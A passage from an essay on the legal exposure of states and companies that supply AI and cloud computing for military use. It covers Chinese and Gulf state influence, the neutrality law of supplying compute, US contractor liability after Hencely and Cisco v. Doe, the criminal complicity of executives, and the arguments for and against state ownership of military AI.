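Chinese law places duties on companies regardless of who owns them. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work in accordance with the law. A 2010 law on defense mobilization lets the authorities requisition civilian property and facilities. In state-owned companies, the Company Law also gives the Communist Party's organization a leading role and a part in discussing major business decisions.

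Private and state-owned Chinese companies share a general duty to cooperate with the intelligence agencies, so a foreign customer worried about Chinese intelligence gains little by choosing a private Chinese cloud over a state-owned one. Under the law of state responsibility, that duty alone does not make everything a Chinese company does an act of China, but a specific order under it would make the ordered conduct one. The American Defense Production Act is narrower, because it concerns the supply of goods and services and imposes no general duty to help the intelligence agencies.

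In the Gulf, the state's influence works more through ownership and appointments. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42 in 2024, G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the Emirates' national security adviser. If someone with both jobs tells a company to help the armed forces, outsiders can hardly know which role they are acting in, and responsibility may depend on that.

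Saudi Arabia has also drafted a Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign governments keep data centers in the kingdom under their own law. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* calls it an early practical test of a proposed framework for such "digital embassies". The host state would have little say over what happened in a data center on its own territory, which could cause it difficulties if the foreign government went to war.

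### What a neutral state may supply

The law of neutrality protects a neutral country's territory from attack and also puts duties on its government. A neutral government may not supply a state at war with "war-ships, ammunition, or war material" (quoted in Tang 2026, *Mandatory Neutrality Law*). But under the Hague Conventions of 1907, it need not stop private companies from exporting arms to either side. If it does restrict them, it must treat both sides alike.

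When the neutrality rules were written, a government arsenal was usually easy to tell from a private merchant, but a state-owned cloud provider is harder to classify. Suppose a neutral country's state-owned provider rents a thousand AI chips to the army of a country at war. If the neutral government arranged the deal, it has supplied a belligerent, assuming that computing power counts as war material, which no treaty settles. If the company sold the service on its ordinary terms, it could use the International Law Commission's reasoning to argue that the sale was private trade. The other belligerent would probably reject that argument, since the neutral government takes the profit and could easily stop the sale. The other belligerent has the better case if the company will sell to only one side.

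Under Article 8 of Hague Convention V, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using telegraph or telephone cables, whether the state or a company owns them. By analogy, a cloud owned by a neutral state could keep serving both armies. But a cloud can also store and analyze intelligence, while a cable only carries messages. CCDCOE, a cyber defense center affiliated with NATO, notes that views differ on how the article applies to computer infrastructure.

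Article 3 of the same convention is stricter. A belligerent may not set up its own station on neutral territory to communicate with its forces, or use one it built there before the war for purely military purposes if the station was never open to the public. Under Article 5, the neutral state must not allow either. If the rule extends to data centers, a neutral state would find it harder to justify hosting a foreign army's private facility than letting that army use a public cloud. Separating military from civilian systems protects the civilian ones from attack, but on neutral territory it could weaken the host's legal position.

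Secret ownership can make a neutral state's position even worse. For decades, the CIA and West German (later German) intelligence secretly controlled the Swiss company Crypto AG, which sold rigged cipher machines to governments in more than 120 countries. Rodriguez writes in *Operation RUBICON* that Swiss intelligence knew of the operation by 1993 at the latest and let it continue until 2018. Switzerland could not easily call the sales ordinary private trade once its officials knew who controlled the company.

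This assumes that states still observe neutrality. Tang notes the view that the UN Charter's system of collective security has replaced the duties of neutrality, or that states have let them lapse. Many governments have sent Ukraine weapons since 2022 without joining the war. If a government may openly arm a victim of aggression, it may also rent that victim servers, which is a lesser form of help, but it has to be right about who the aggressor is.

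### Suing the company in American courts

American law protects a military contractor mainly when it followed the government's instructions. Under *Yearsley* (1940), a contractor is not liable for carrying out the government's valid instructions. *Boyle* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outward, as the military had specified. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer of military equipment is protected from claims over its design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers the manufacturer knew about.

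In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided on April 22, 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court refused to give contractors the broader protection from lawsuits in war zones that they wanted and that some lower courts had granted. In 2016, a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up with a bomb he had built inside Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor for negligent supervision. The Army had concluded that Fluor failed to escort the man as its contract required. The Court held that Hencely could sue under South Carolina law because the military had neither ordered nor authorized what Fluor did.

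Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the case would put military decisions on trial. The Army had approved the bomber despite knowing of his past Taliban ties, and Fluor was likely to blame the Army. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), Alito also expected lawyers to demand sensitive combat documents.

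Nobody has applied *Hencely* to an AI system, but its reasoning extends to one fairly easily. Suppose a contractor runs a government-owned data center on an American base and skips the required checks on visitors, and a saboteur starts a fire that injures a soldier. Government ownership of the building would not protect the contractor from liability, but an Army order to skip the checks probably would.

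A model developer is in a weaker position than the helicopter maker because it sells much the same product to everyone. The Court noted that *Boyle* generally does not protect the maker of a stock product, and the Pentagon does not write precise specifications for how a language model should answer. Testing a model before installing it is a weak form of approval. On the third condition, warning the government of known dangers, a developer that has told the department its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, as Anthropic did, is in a better position than one that promised they were reliable enough.

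A plaintiff would still have to prove negligence, and might need secret evidence that the government refuses to release. Even so, contractors are likely to rethink their risks and prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). Congress could restore the protection by statute, as it once did for contractors in atomic weapons tests.

### Claims of aiding abuses abroad

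People abroad who say an American company helped a government abuse them have lost their main way to sue in federal court. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco developed surveillance technology that China used to find and arrest them. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which gives federal courts jurisdiction over foreigners' claims for violations of international law. On June 23 the Court held that judges may not create new rights to sue under that statute, so nobody can use it to sue a company for aiding such violations. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act applies only to someone who "subjects" another person to torture, not to those who help. The votes were 6-3 and 8-1, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*.

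The decision protects suppliers to foreign governments most. Palestinians whose calls an Israeli unit stored on Azure, for example, could no longer use the Alien Tort Statute to sue Microsoft in the United States for aiding abuses. The decision also undermines suits over American operations. In 2024 a Virginia jury awarded $42 million under the same statute to three Iraqis who had suffered abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, where the contractor CACI supplied interrogators.

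Plaintiffs can still bring ordinary negligence claims under state law, and *Hencely* helps them. But an American soldier injured on an American base has a much simpler claim than a foreign victim, who has to persuade an American court to hear a case about events abroad. Together the two rulings make it easier to sue a careless contractor and harder to sue a company that knowingly assists a foreign government's abuses. That result is odd, though the justices reached it by asking what Congress had enacted.

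### When executives can face prosecution

Neither ruling limits criminal law, under which individuals can be prosecuted even when their company is immune from a civil suit. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz, and his deputy to death. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. In 2021 French judges opened a formal criminal investigation of the former head of Amesys for complicity in torture, over a surveillance system the company had sold to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya.

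These cases depended largely on what the seller knew. International tribunals have generally required that the assistance had a substantial effect on the crime and that the helper knew it would contribute. The statute of the International Criminal Court is narrower in one respect, because the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Few executives who sell a general-purpose model to a military have that purpose.

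Prosecutors would find it hard to convict the head of a company that could not see how an army used its model. But an executive may learn of abuses later, and one who keeps supplying a unit after investigators have shown that it uses the product for torture is in a far worse position than one who signed the contract without warning. This gives companies an incentive not to look for abuses, since looking creates evidence that they knew. A court may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a developer shut out of a classified network can truthfully say that it had no way to look.

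American prosecutors could charge an American executive under the War Crimes Act for aiding a war crime, but they work for the government that ordered the operation and are unlikely to pursue a supplier for helping with it. Foreign courts are the more realistic threat, mainly to executives who travel. The standards for conduct short of a crime are mostly voluntary. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office have begun a project to write guidelines for companies that supply military AI.

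### The case for public ownership

If the government owned its military AI infrastructure, an elected administration would answer for it directly. Military staff would run the system under Article 4, and nobody could argue about whether a supplier had acted on its own. Congress, inspectors general and government auditors could examine the center without being blocked by a company's trade secrets. No executive could threaten to withdraw service in a war, and the government would have less reason to punish a company for refusing. Civilians would gain the most, because military and civilian systems would be separate.

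The government could get many of these benefits without employing every technician. It has owned laboratories and ammunition plants for decades while contractors ran them. If it owned a data center, it would choose the site, control who entered and keep the machines if it replaced the operator. *Hencely* also means that people harmed by an operator's carelessness could still sue the operator.

### The case against it

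The practical objections to state ownership are cost and skill, since commercial providers operate at a much larger scale. South Korea's military platform is about to gain 16 chips, while Anthropic used 500,000 in Indiana to train Claude. The comparison is unfair to the ministry, which wants to adapt existing models rather than train a leading one. But Israel also relied on Amazon, despite having a strong technology sector and its own government systems, because Amazon's AI services gave "significant operational effectiveness" by comparison, Just Security reports.

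The United States can afford more. El Capitan, a government-owned supercomputer for nuclear weapons work at the Livermore laboratory in California, cost about $600 million and was the world's fastest when it entered the rankings in 2024. A government could build several such machines, but it would have to replace them every few years and compete with AI companies for engineers. South Korea chose a consortium that includes Samsung SDS, Naver Cloud and Kakao to build and run even its civilian National AI Computing Center, according to Edaily. The 2016 hack also shows that state ownership does not make a data center secure.

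The more serious objection to state ownership is that it concentrates power. Microsoft could cut off an Israeli intelligence unit because it owned the servers, and Anthropic could refuse a contract because it owned the model. If a government owned both, only its own officials could refuse. Employees of a public laboratory can resign or complain to Congress, but they cannot take the product away from their employer. A president who wanted to use AI to track opponents would have fewer people to persuade, and the work would be secret from the start. Private ownership also concentrates power, in a handful of companies that nobody elected, but those companies can check the government and one another.

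This objection applies much more to models than to buildings. A government that owned its data centers but licensed models from several competing companies would get most of the physical protection for civilians, and each developer could still refuse to supply the next version. The government would not fully control how the models behave, because it would be running models trained by others, as Los Alamos does with OpenAI's. That dependence is an advantage for people who fear an unchecked state, but it means a commander could still face a refusal in the middle of a war.
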